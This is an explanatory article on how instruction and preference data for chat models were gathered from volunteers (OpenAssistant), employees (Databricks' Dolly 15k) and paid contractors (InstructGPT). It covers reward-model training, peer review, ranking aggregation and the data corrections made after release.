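# Volunteers, employees and paid contractors as sources of instruction and preference data for language models

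## What are instruction and preference data, and who can supply them?

Developers use instruction data and preference data to turn a language model into a chat assistant. Instruction data are demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. Preference data record which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person preferred. A contributor is anyone who writes, reviews or ranks this material, paid or not.

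Developers have drawn on three main groups of contributors. OpenAssistant, an open project with a website run by the German non-profit LAION, recruited volunteers from the public. Databricks, an American data-software company, asked its own staff to contribute in the spring of 2023 and published the result as Dolly 15k. Commercial laboratories such as OpenAI still hire people for the task as of late 2026.

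### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. This task doesn't teach it to answer questions. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows the output of an old open model, GPT-J, before and after further training. When asked for five science fiction books to read next, the original model wrote about procrastination in the voice of someone who had read nothing all year. After training on about 50,000 demonstrations, it wrote a numbered list of five titles, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* appeared twice.

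*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from the pretrained model GPT-3. Most later projects copied this method. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce demonstrations written by contributors. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the prompt, each successive token of the contributor's response becomes more probable. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), "We're trying to show the model how to behave." OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

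Take an invented prompt: "My bread dough hasn't risen after two hours. What should I do?" A contributor might write this demonstration: "Move the bowl somewhere warmer and give it another hour. If nothing happens, the yeast was probably dead. Stir a fresh teaspoon into a little lukewarm water, wait until it foams, and knead it in." For preference data, the contributor instead reads responses that already exist, perhaps these two:

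- Response A: "Put the dough in a warmer spot and check again in an hour. If it still hasn't risen, try new yeast."
- Response B: "Dough rises because yeast turns sugar into gas. People have baked with yeast for thousands of years."

The contributor ranks A above B because B, though entirely true, does not help the person with the flat dough. Ranking takes a different skill from writing, since many people who could not have written the advice about foaming yeast can see that A is the better answer.

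No collection of rankings can cover every response that a model might produce, so developers fit a second model to the rankings they have. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. For each ranked pair, training pushes down the following quantity, the loss:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the contributor preferred (w for "winner") and y_l is the other one (l for "loser"). r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference in scores, it gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer y_w to y_l. The negative natural logarithm makes the loss small when that estimate is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0.

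If the reward model scores A and B equally, the estimated probability that the contributor prefers A is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If A scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If B scores two points higher, although the contributor preferred A, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the finished scores so that their contributors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

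In practice their contributors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, because one ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The researchers averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and processed them together. When they had instead shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. OpenAssistant's developers adopted the same loss (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*).

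The last stage, reinforcement learning, needs no new human labels. The fine-tuned model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts for this. It also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its supervised fine-tuned version, because a reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and optimizing against it for long enough will produce text that scores well but isn't good.

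OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred it to a model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time, so also training on rankings improved the model considerably.

Those percentages are based on contractors' opinions. The contractors' agreement rate, the share of cases in which two people judging the same item give the same answer, was about 73%. It matters who the contributors are because, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, their training fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

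### Why open projects wanted human writers

In early 2023, a model could already write demonstrations for less than a cent each, so it was not obvious why anyone should recruit thousands of people. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had shown this at Stanford in March, in *Alpaca*. They started from 175 instructions with human-written answers, showed samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it generate 52,000 demonstrations for under $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on these cost less than another $100. In a blind comparison judged by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and the judges had a stake in the result, but it was enough to make the method look like good value for money.

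Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, they had not built adequate safety measures, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build competing models. The version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) dated the day after Alpaca's release assigned users whatever rights OpenAI had in the output and let them use it for any purpose, including sale, provided they complied with the terms. Those terms also barred them from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A customer could therefore publish the 52,000 answers as a book but would break the contract by training a rival chatbot on them.

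Databricks faced this problem with its first Dolly model, from March 2023, which was GPT-J fine-tuned on Alpaca's data. Because GPT-J was open source, LLaMA's licence was no longer an obstacle to commercial use, but OpenAI's terms still were. In *Hello Dolly*, a blog note of 24 March, the programmer Willison (2023) regretted the reuse of "license-encumbered" samples and doubted that a free replacement would take long. Databricks announced one 19 days later in *Free Dolly* (2023), recalling that the most common question about the first Dolly had been whether people could use it commercially, and that the answer had been "probably not!" In SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), Ghodsi gave the answer as a plain no.

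The "probably" seems more accurate. Terms of use are a contract, and it is debatable whether they bind someone who downloads a dataset but never opened an OpenAI account. Users argued about this in *Alpaca in dataset*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about an OpenAssistant model. One said that a company that had never accepted the terms could not be violating them. Another replied that most businesses would rather avoid the trouble than test the point against a firm with OpenAI's resources. For a company like Databricks, which wanted other companies to build products on its model, the doubt alone was reason enough to start again with human writers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) still contain the restriction for individual users, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain a similar, qualified one for companies.

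Kilcher and colleagues, who organised OpenAssistant, thought machine-written datasets were limited in complexity, creativity and quality because their makers worked from a fixed list of instruction types. Good human feedback was expensive, and the laboratories that paid for it often kept it to themselves, so the organisers wanted to create a public supply.

Both projects therefore told contributors not to use chatbots. OpenAssistant banned people it caught pasting from ChatGPT and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", though Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that some generated text had probably slipped through. They did, however, train one released model on a mix of OpenAssistant's conversations and other collections, including Code Alpaca and Vicuna, whose responses came from language models. Those two supplied about 26,500 of the roughly 88,400 training examples,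 and Dolly 15k supplied another 14,250.

### Three sourcing models

A developer who has decided to use human contributors must still choose where to find them. Volunteers, employees and paid contractors differ as sources of data in four respects.

| | Who contributes | Why they take part | Who checks the work | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer model | Unpaid members of the public | Interest in the project, recognition from others in it | Other volunteers, backed by moderators | Often no single owner; the organisers publish it |
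| Employee model | A company's own staff | Their employer asks them to, sometimes with a contest | Colleagues, if anyone | The company |
| Contractor model | People hired for the task | Pay | The laboratory, or a vendor on its behalf | Usually the laboratory |

OpenAssistant drew more than 13,500 volunteers, who rated and ranked one another's messages and earned points on a leaderboard. Under LAION's *Terms of Service*, users accepted that typing text into the site created no copyrighted work.

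Databricks had about 5,000 employees and held a contest to get them to write examples. It checked the examples only lightly. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that employees could adjust their colleagues' examples. In its notes on the dataset, Databricks acknowledged that it kept the instructions short so that more people would finish the task, and that this may have made the data less consistent. The company holds the copyright and released the data under a share-alike licence, which allows reuse if adapted versions carry the same licence.

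A laboratory that pays contributors has far more control over who takes part. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and Scale AI, a vendor (a company that recruits and manages contractors and sells their output to laboratories). The researchers chose people who did well on a screening test. They also wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

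Differences between the assistants that came out of these efforts can't be credited simply to who contributed the data, because the type of data also varied. OpenAssistant collected demonstrations and rankings, Dolly 15k contains only demonstrations, and laboratories buy both. Dolly 15k can therefore support supervised fine-tuning but has no rankings from which to fit a reward model. If a model trained on it does worse than InstructGPT, the missing rankings may be the reason, however well the employees wrote.

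Even OpenAI's and Open Assistant's rankings differ. OpenAI had people rank responses sampled from a model. Open Assistant's published plan was to do the same, but its volunteers instead ranked replies that other volunteers had written. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why reinforcement learning helped their models less than it had helped OpenAI's. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers trying out its models, whereas the volunteers and the Databricks employees mostly made up their own. OpenAI used its data to train versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters, while Databricks used its data to train a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family.

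## How did OpenAssistant get volunteers to write and check conversations?

OpenAssistant's volunteers had no obligation to the project and could leave halfway through a conversation. The organisers therefore split conversations into small tasks and had volunteers check one another's work.

OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of design slides from 4 January 2023, already described most of the system. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version people can use.) The slides gave 15 January as the launch date, and the oldest message in the published data is from the evening of the 16th. The designers wanted exchanges in which one participant, the prompter, has a task in mind and the other, the assistant, tries to carry it out. The prompter may clarify the request, add to it or change their mind, but the designers were not aiming for small talk.

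### Conversation trees and single-step tasks

The volunteers' messages formed conversation trees. Each tree starts from one prompt, and any message in it can have several replies. *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the documentation for OpenAssistant's second dataset, shows part of one tree. The opening prompt is "Why can't we divide by 0?" and two assistant replies answer it. In reply to the second, a prompter complains that "Math is confusing" and brings up irrational numbers, and another assistant reply explains them.

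Any path from the opening prompt down to a later message is a thread, in which the two roles take turns as in an ordinary conversation. A thread that ends with an assistant reply can serve as a demonstration. When a message has two assistant replies, volunteers can rank them, so the same tree also produces preference data. Volunteers played both roles, so an "assistant reply" in this dataset is usually written by a person answering as a good chatbot would.

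Volunteers could write a single message instead of a whole conversation. Kilcher and colleagues chose this single-step method because if a volunteer wrote one reply and never came back, the reply stayed in the conversation tree and someone else could continue from it. Each message in a thread may therefore have a different author. Volunteers could pick a type of task or let the site choose one at random, weighted towards the tasks the project needed most.

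The simplest writing task was to make up an opening prompt. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to ask about real needs, vary their phrasing, and avoid requests the assistant could only refuse. They had similar freedom when continuing a conversation as the prompter, and could ask a follow-up question, change the request or change the subject.

Under the guidelines, volunteers replying as the assistant were to use only facts supported by credible sources, warn readers about risky subjects such as medicine and law, and give at least two common viewpoints if the prompter asked for an opinion. They were also to keep replies concise, although the site had a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer ones.

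In the other tasks, volunteers checked messages. In a labelling task, a volunteer read a message and the conversation before it, then said whether the message was spam or broke a guideline, for instance by containing hate speech or someone's personal details. The volunteer could also rate the message on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. The guidelines told reviewers to research the facts in an assistant reply and to skip the task if they couldn't judge them. The software averaged the ratings. In a sample record from the OASST2 documentation, a machine-written passage has an average quality score of 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on three ratings.

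In a ranking task, a volunteer dragged the replies to a message into order of preference, or marked all of them as factually incorrect. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first, ignore length, and rank an admission of not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one.

### From opening prompt to finished tree

Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, three other volunteers reviewed each new opening prompt, such as the question about dividing by zero, and it needed a score of at least 0.6 to pass. They don't define the score, but if it is the share of favourable reviews, two out of three were enough. This first review mattered more than any other because a bad opening prompt could waste dozens of later tasks.

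A prompt also had to be chosen in a lottery before it could grow into a tree. Volunteers submitted far more prompts than they could answer, so the software picked some at random and left the rest waiting. Kilcher and colleagues describe the lottery as coming before the review, but OpenAssistant also refers to waiting prompts with a positive review, so volunteers must have reviewed at least some prompts before the lottery.

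Once a conversation tree started growing, volunteers wrote two assistant replies to the prompt. A volunteer then continued each reply as the prompter, and each continuation got two more assistant replies. The software steered writers towards messages with fewer than two replies. Three volunteers reviewed every new message. The tree stopped growing at nine messages, and three volunteers then ranked each set of competing replies.

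LAION's documentation page *Get Message Tree State* lists ten states a message tree could be in, including a backlog for trees awaiting ranking. The software released trees from the backlog when a language ran short of ranking tasks. Once its ranking was complete, a tree was ready for export into the dataset.

A tree ended early, with the status "aborted low-grade", if reviewers judged the opening prompt to be spam or unsuitable, or if more than four people flagged the prompt. If a reply got more than four flags, the system deleted only that reply and the messages below it, since those would make little sense without it.

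The state name "halted by moderator" is slightly misleading because moderators could stop a tree by hand, but the software also halted one automatically when more than 25 people skipped the chance to reply to one of its messages. Some of these trees may have been halted only because they contained a question that nobody wanted to answer.

OpenAssistant published the number of trees in each state when collection stopped in November 2023:

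| State | Meaning | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt review | Volunteers have yet to finish checking the prompt | 4,319 |
| Prompt lottery | The prompt is waiting for the draw | 44,550 |
| Growing | Volunteers are adding and reviewing replies | 3,102 |
| Ranking | Volunteers are ranking the replies | 20 |
| Ready for export | The tree is complete | 13,854 |
| Aborted low-grade | The tree failed on quality | 1,708 |
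| Halted by moderator | A moderator or the automatic rule stopped the tree | 3,089 |

Of the 18,651 trees that had reached an end, 74% were complete, 17% had halted and 9% had aborted.

### How much of the work was checking?

Under the published settings, a finished tree needed the following tasks:

| Part of the tree | Messages to write | Reviews | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
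| Assistant replies to the prompt | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompter replies | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Assistant replies to those | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 9 |

That makes 45 tasks, of which 36 (80%) are checks. Checking probably took up less than 80% of the volunteers' time, because a careful assistant reply takes longer to write than to label. Also, the site required only the basic questions for about nine in ten reviews of prompter replies.

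The settings changed during the collection, so the 80% describes one configuration, but the reported totals are close to it. Kilcher and colleagues counted more than 625,000 completed tasks and 152,867 messages written by people, so writing made up just under a quarter of the tasks and checking made up the rest. It makes sense that checking fell slightly below 80%, because most of the prompts never became trees and so volunteers had nothing to rank for them.

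The split of checking tasks between reviews and rankings is harder to work out. The dataset has 461,292 quality ratings, or 2.9 per message, which fits the setting of three reviews. But if every rating came from a separate task, ratings and human-written messages would account for about 614,000 tasks, leaving only about 11,000 for ranking. Ranking every set of replies in the completed trees three times would have taken nearly 99,000. Part of the gap may exist because volunteers could also rate a message during other tasks. Earlier settings may also have required fewer rankings.

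The launch announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (Kilcher, 2023), advertised "over 600k human-generated data points". That figure probably counts messages and ratings together, since their total is about 600,000. If so, three quarters of the data points were ratings of text.

### Points, leaderboards and the Trollboard

The organisers couldn't pay people for all the checking, so they awarded points for every completed task. Volunteers earned more for an assistant reply than for an opening prompt because replies took more effort. Open Assistant's original plan also promised merchandise to the top contributors.

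Volunteers got some points as soon as they submitted a reply, but a large part of the reward depended on how other volunteers later judged it. Suppose two people answer the question about dividing by zero. If reviewers accept both replies and the rankers prefer the first, its author can earn many more points. The second author can lose points if volunteers label that reply as spam or vote it down. Because the points depended on peer review, the organisers didn't have to read and grade every reply themselves.

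The site displayed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, so a newcomer could compete for the day's top place without catching up with people who had started in January. Points also raised a volunteer's level, which marked long service. Kilcher and colleagues suggested that higher levels might one day give access to more engaging tasks.

Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. The moderators were also volunteers, and there were few of them relative to the number of users, so the Trollboard let them start with the people most likely to be causing trouble. They could delete one message or everything a user had written, and the software excluded deleted messages from the training data.

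Kilcher and colleagues considered the Trollboard effective but did not report how many offenders it exposed. To test the moderation as a whole, they ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages. The average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% among deleted messages and 0.18% among retained ones. For attacks on a person's identity, the averages were 0.65% and 0.12%.

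The moderation clearly removed some of the worst material. But even deleted messages had low scores, so most deletions must have had other causes. Kilcher and colleagues mention factual errors, bad grammar and the automatic deletion of replies beneath a deleted message. By November, volunteers and moderators had rejected or deleted 19,296 of the 208,584 messages, about one in eleven, and OpenAssistant lists a wrong language tag as a frequent reason for deletion. These figures don't measure how many false but polite answers got through. Catching those depended on reviewers doing the research called for in the guidelines.

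### How did the project merge conflicting rankings?

Volunteers often disagreed about which reply was better, but training a reward model requires a single ranking. Kilcher and colleagues combined the volunteers' rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman devised in the 1980s, with the replies as candidates and the rankers as voters.

The method is easiest to see in a case where the majority contradicts itself. Take nine volunteers who rank three replies, A, B and C:

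- Four volunteers rank them A, B, C.
- Three volunteers rank them B, C, A.
- Two volunteers rank them C, A, B.

The first step is to compare the replies two at a time. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, because the four volunteers in the first group and the two in the last all put A above B. B beats C by 7 to 2, but C beats A by 5 to 4. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all three.

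Ranked pairs sorts these results by strength and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a cycle:

1. B over C is the strongest result, with 7 votes, so the method accepts it.
2. A over B comes next, with 6 votes. It doesn't conflict with B over C, so the method accepts it too.
3. C over A has 5 votes. Accepting it would close the loop, so the method skips it.

The software builds the final order by repeatedly taking the reply that no remaining reply beats, which gives A, then B, then C. This order sets aside the narrowest majority and keeps the two larger ones. Averaging the positions would not have produced a winner, because A and B both have an average position of 17/9, or about 1.9.

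The published settings allowed only two replies to a message. With three rankers, ranked pairs then gives the same result as a majority vote, because a cycle needs at least three replies. The method mattered only where the settings had allowed more replies. Even then, three rankers could produce a cycle in which every pair was decided by 2 votes to 1, and the software would have needed another rule to break the tie.

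Merging also discards the margin of each vote. A reply that wins by 3 votes to 0 gets the same rank as one that wins by 2 to 1, and the message records in the main dataset contain the rank rather than the votes. Someone who trains a reward model on those ranks can't tell a clear preference from a narrow one.

### What did the volunteers produce?

By April 2023, the dataset held 161,443 messages, including 8,576 generated by language models. Even if all 8,576 were assistant replies, people had written at least 61,000 assistant replies in three months, before any filtering. Open Assistant's original goal was more than 50,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

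Kilcher and colleagues classed 10,968 of the 66,497 trees (16%) as complete, and these held 57% of all messages. Most of the other trees, 52,159 of them, were single prompts still in the lottery. The organisers also released the opening prompts as a separate file, so other developers could use the ones that nobody had answered.

Opening prompts made up 41% of all messages, though a nine-message tree needs only one opening prompt. Volunteers would have had to write another 417,000 messages to turn every waiting prompt into a tree of that size. Including reviews and rankings, they would have had to do about 2.1 million more tasks, over three times as many as they had completed.

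Kilcher and colleagues call writing prompts "particularly popular", but they also report that many users most enjoyed replying as the assistant. A person can think of a prompt in a minute, while a good answer may take half an hour of reading, so even someone who divided their time equally between the two tasks would produce far more prompts. The numbers of prompts and replies are therefore better evidence of which task people would do in bulk than of which one they enjoyed.

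The message counts also depend on which tasks the site handed out. Under the published settings, the site closed prompt writing in any language that had more than 1,000 prompts waiting. Across the dataset's 35 languages, that limit would have kept the pool to about 35,000 prompts, but it reached 52,159. The organisers probably introduced or tightened the limit after the surplus had appeared.

Volunteers seem to have kept up with checking fairly well, even though the work was dull. Messages had nearly three ratings on average. When the project ended, only 20 trees were waiting for rankings, while 3,102 were still growing, meaning they lacked replies, reviews of replies, or both.

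### Why did the project end?

On 24 October 2023, Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced in a video that OpenAssistant was finished. Willison writes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team considered the project a success because other developers had used its data for training, but could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. LAION's website still has a notice that the project "has now concluded".

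In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a complaint on the project's GitHub page, a supporter called JuliaBonita blamed weak leadership and poor communication, and argued that money and help would have come if the team had explained its difficulties. Another participant replied that everyone involved was basically a volunteer with a job and a life elsewhere, and that the team had posted an update on the chat service Discord in late September. Someone commenting on the team's behalf said that the founders all had other obligations and that there weren't enough qualified volunteers willing to contribute or take over the management.

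The growth between OpenAssistant's two datasets shows how far contributions had slowed by then. The first release is a snapshot from 12 April 2023, and the second runs to 5 November. The count of completed trees here comes from the export files, and the first file holds slightly fewer trees than Kilcher and colleagues counted as complete.

| | 16 January to 12 April | 12 April to 5 November |
|---|---|---|
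| Length in days | 86 | 207 |
| New opening prompts | 66,497 | 4,145 |
| Other new messages | 94,946 | 42,996 |
| Other new messages per day | 1,104 | 208 |
| Newly completed trees | 10,364 | 3,490 |

The fall in opening prompts may have happened because the organisers limited that task. The daily rate of other messages is a fairer measure of volunteer activity, and it fell by about four fifths.

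Fading publicity could have contributed to the fall, since Kilcher and colleagues noticed that new volunteers had arrived in large numbers when YouTube videos about the project appeared. The April release may also have made the work look finished. The tasks could be tedious too. In a survey of 270 volunteers, 62% found them enjoyable and engaging, but 41% found them repetitive. The organisers recruited the respondents through Discord, where the keenest volunteers gathered, so the people who had left probably liked the tasks less.

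Later contributions did more to complete conversation trees. Between April and November, the whole collection grew by about 47,100 messages and the completed trees grew by about 46,300, while the pool of waiting prompts shrank by 7,600. A smaller group of volunteers was finishing conversations that the earlier, larger group had started. But the site still needed servers, moderators and a manager, and those needs would not have fallen by four fifths as the contributions did.

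The team described a shortage of people to run the project, and the data are consistent with that. Volunteers were still adding messages on the morning of 5 November, twelve days after Kilcher's video. The repository for the second dataset, OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023), dates from 24 December. It includes the 3,102 trees still growing and the 4,319 prompts still under review.

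## How did Databricks get its employees to write Dolly 15k?

Databricks collected Dolly 15k in about a week, so unlike OpenAssistant, it didn't have to keep contributors involved for months. It used a contest and many emails to persuade busy employees to take on the extra task.

### A week-long contest

Databricks set out to match the roughly 13,000 demonstrations behind InstructGPT. It thought its employees could produce a better dataset than OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors had, because there were far more employees and many of them were curious about language models.

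Writing the demonstrations was harder than Databricks expected because every answer had to be original. Copying text from ChatGPT would have recreated the legal problem the dataset was meant to solve.

Databricks offered an award to the 20 most productive contributors but didn't specify the award in its announcement. It published a leaderboard every night. Databricks didn't explain how it scored entries, so it is unclear whether a four-paragraph answer counted for more than a one-word classification.

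Mike Conover, one of the engineers who built Dolly, described the collection in Latent Space's *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the release. His team made some Google Forms, and Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive, emailed thousands of staff twice a day telling them to complete the forms. Participation was officially by invitation, but such frequent emails from a chief executive are hard to ignore. Conover also credited his colleagues' enthusiasm, saying that they wanted to be part of something and wanted the data to be useful because it was their own company's project.

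Databricks had doubted that it would collect 10,000 records, each an instruction with its response. It collected more than 15,000 within a week, then closed the contest out of concern for its employees' productivity.

Databricks says it planned the contest, ran it and trained the new model between releasing the first Dolly on 24 March 2023 and the second on 12 April.

### Eight kinds of task

Databricks took most of its task categories from the InstructGPT paper. It described seven of them at launch, with examples:

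| Category | What the employee did | Databricks' example |
|---|---|---|
| Open QA | Asked and answered a question without a reference text | Why do people like comedy films? |
| Closed QA | Asked a question that a reference text answers | The ratio of protons to neutrons, from a passage about the atom |
| Information extraction | Copied a Wikipedia paragraph and picked out facts | Names, weights or measurements |
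| Summarization | Condensed a Wikipedia passage | A short summary |
| Brainstorming | Listed ideas or options | Fun things to do with friends this weekend |
| Classification | Sorted items or judged a short text | Animal, mineral or vegetable; the sentiment of a film review |
| Creative writing | Wrote something imaginative | A poem or a love letter |

Databricks added an eighth category, which it described as open-ended and free-form in the dataset card, the documentation published with the data. This is presumably "general QA", the eighth label in the data. The names don't make clear how general QA differs from open QA, and employees may well have interpreted the difference in different ways.

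Three of the categories require a reference text, which employees took from Wikipedia, the only web source Databricks allowed. They pasted the passage into its own field, separate from the instruction and the response. Training on these records therefore gives a model practice at answering from a supplied document, which a company would want if its assistant had to answer from its manuals. Some passages still contained Wikipedia's bracketed citation numbers, which Databricks advised users of the dataset to remove.

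Some categories took much more effort than others. Conover said summarization was the hardest to collect because the texts were long and the writer had to think. He said listing the people and places in a Wikipedia passage was something he could more or less do while watching television.

He also valued long answers. His team had noticed that models fine-tuned on short responses give short responses, so a dataset full of one-word classifications would produce a terse assistant. One employee's answer on how to build a campfire was four paragraphs long. Conover thought that ChatGPT had already taught people what a good assistant's answer looks like, and that many employees wrote in that style without much instruction.

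### Answering colleagues' questions

At first, each employee made up both the question and the answer. This helps accuracy, since people who answer their own questions tend to ask about things they already know, but real users mostly ask about things they don't know.

Halfway through the collection, Databricks began letting employees answer questions their colleagues had posed. They had to rephrase the question and were supposed to choose only ones they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. Someone might take "How do I build a campfire?", reword it as "What's the best way to get a fire going at a campsite?" and write a new answer. This let employees who had run out of ideas keep contributing, and it added a second wording of the question to the dataset.

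In the card, Databricks suggested using a paraphrasing model to vary the wording of the prompts, which Conover compared to flipping photographs to get more training images. He also remembered paraphrasing as one of the original task types. No category has that label, so he may have been thinking of the rephrased questions.

Ghodsi told Tech Brew that employees tweaked colleagues' examples, which sounds more like editing existing records than adding new ones. The card is more specific and probably more accurate.

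Either way, this was a much weaker check than OpenAssistant's peer review, in which volunteers could stop a bad prompt from going any further. A Databricks employee could skip a bad question, but it stayed in the pool. An employee who noticed a wrong answer could write a better one, but Databricks described no step for replacing the wrong answer or letting colleagues vote to remove it.

Reviewing each record three times, as OpenAssistant did, would have added about 45,000 tasks to the 15,000 that employees had already completed. Reading is quicker than writing, but Databricks was already worried about lost productivity and had good reason not to ask employees for reviews.

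### Why were the guidelines so short?

Databricks gave employees only a brief description of each task and some typical prompts, so that more of them would finish. It conceded in the card that this came "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance to an annotation rubric" (a written list of criteria for grading a response), and added the warning "Caveat emptor" ("let the buyer beware").

Short guidelines made more sense for Databricks than they would have for OpenAI. If a thorough set takes 20 minutes to read, the roughly 40 contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired would spend about 13 hours reading in total, and each would then apply the guidelines to hundreds of examples. 5,000 Databricks employees would spend nearly 1,700 hours reading in order to write an average of three records each. Many employees would have given up partway through the instructions.

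The lack of a rubric may have made the responses less consistent. One employee might summarize a passage in a sentence while another wrote two paragraphs, and both could reasonably think they had done what Databricks asked. A model trained on both gets no clear signal about how long a summary should be. The variety may also have helped, because users disagree about the right length too. Databricks left the extent of any loss in consistency unclear, and "possibly" is probably as much as anyone could say without having several people do the same task and comparing the results.

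The loose guidelines still matter to people who use the category labels. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ways to shorten prompts, took 664 prompts from Dolly 15k, more than from any other source. It treats the prompts' categories as "human gold standard labels" and uses them for its analysis by category. Having people assign the labels is an advantage over having a program guess them, but "gold standard" is generous for labels from a quick contest with brief instructions and no record of a second person checking them.

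### How many employees took part?

In its launch post, Databricks credited the dataset to "more than 5,000 Databricks employees" and gave the same figure for its entire workforce. If both numbers are right, nearly every employee contributed, which seems unlikely.

Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the dataset represented "close to 5,000 employees across 40 countries". If that was the company's headcount, the dataset can't have had more than 5,000 authors. In the dataset card, Databricks said only "thousands". Most likely, someone writing the launch post used the number of people invited as the number who contributed.

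The size of the dataset doesn't show how many employees wrote it. The 15,015 records would average three each for 5,000 authors, five for 3,000, and seven and a half for 2,000, all believable amounts for someone responding to a reminder email. Even if the 20 prizewinners had written 100 records apiece, the other 4,980 of 5,000 authors would have averaged 2.6. The difficulty with the claim of 5,000 authors is the turnout it requires.

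Conover said the dataset had something of the long tail that is normal in shared projects, where a few people contribute a great deal and most contribute little. He thought it was less pronounced than it would have been on the open internet.

Outsiders can't check any of this against the data, because nothing in a record identifies who wrote it, even by an anonymous number. *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the length of model responses, includes a sample showing that a record has fields for the instruction, the response, the category and, where there is one, the reference text. The exact number of records and the rough number of people invited are known. If "thousands" is accurate, between a couple of thousand and about 5,000 people wrote at least one record. The prizewinners' share of the work is unknown.

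### What did Databricks correct after release?

At launch, Databricks directed people to its GitHub repository for the data. By 21 April the dataset was also on Hugging Face, and Databricks (2023) changed its training code to use that copy. The dataset's public change history on Hugging Face gives some idea of the problems missed before release.

The largest documented correction dealt with duplicated text. In *Fix lines with duplicated response*, the Databricks developer srowen deleted three records whose instruction and response were identical, because he judged that they couldn't be fixed. In another 128 records, the response was identical to the reference text. He removed the reference text from these and moved them to open QA, since all of them could plausibly pass as questions.

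These 131 records are less than 1% of the dataset, but they are good evidence that nobody had systematically checked it. A reviewer would have noticed that a response only repeated the passage above it, and a few lines of code would have found every case. If an employee had pasted the same Wikipedia passage into both fields, the repair also left Wikipedia's prose looking like the employee's own answer, in a category that was supposed to be original.

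Databricks also removed one record with discriminatory content, according to sakusakumura's *databricks-dolly-15k-ja-scored*, the documentation for a Japanese version of the data. This removal and the three deletions account for the drop from 15,015 records to the 15,011 that *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counted.

Getting the corrected file online took several attempts. According to the Hugging Face history, one developer deleted the data file and put the original back. Another then uploaded the new version twice and reversed the change both times. Messages such as "Retry adding new data file" suggest trouble with the upload more than a dispute about the contents. On 4 May, matthayes (2023) opened a request, *restore original*, to bring back the first version and closed it the same day. The corrected file eventually went in under the message "Update with recent fixes", and the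 only later change listed was a citation. Databricks kept the original dataset in a separate branch, so anyone can compare the two.

These corrections all dealt with easily recognised faults. Checking 15,000 answers for accuracy would have been a much larger job. In the finished model's documentation, copied on the Chinese code-sharing site OpenI, Databricks warned that the data might contain typos and factual errors. The software company Cleanlab later reported in *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* that it had found bad records with its own tool.

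### What did the design leave out?

Each Dolly 15k record contains one instruction and one response, so the dataset has no examples of a user asking a follow-up question or complaining that the first answer was confusing. Both are common in OpenAssistant's conversation trees. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the ten categories into which OpenAI had sorted its InstructGPT prompts. Databricks had no equivalent for two of them, "Chat" and "Rewrite".

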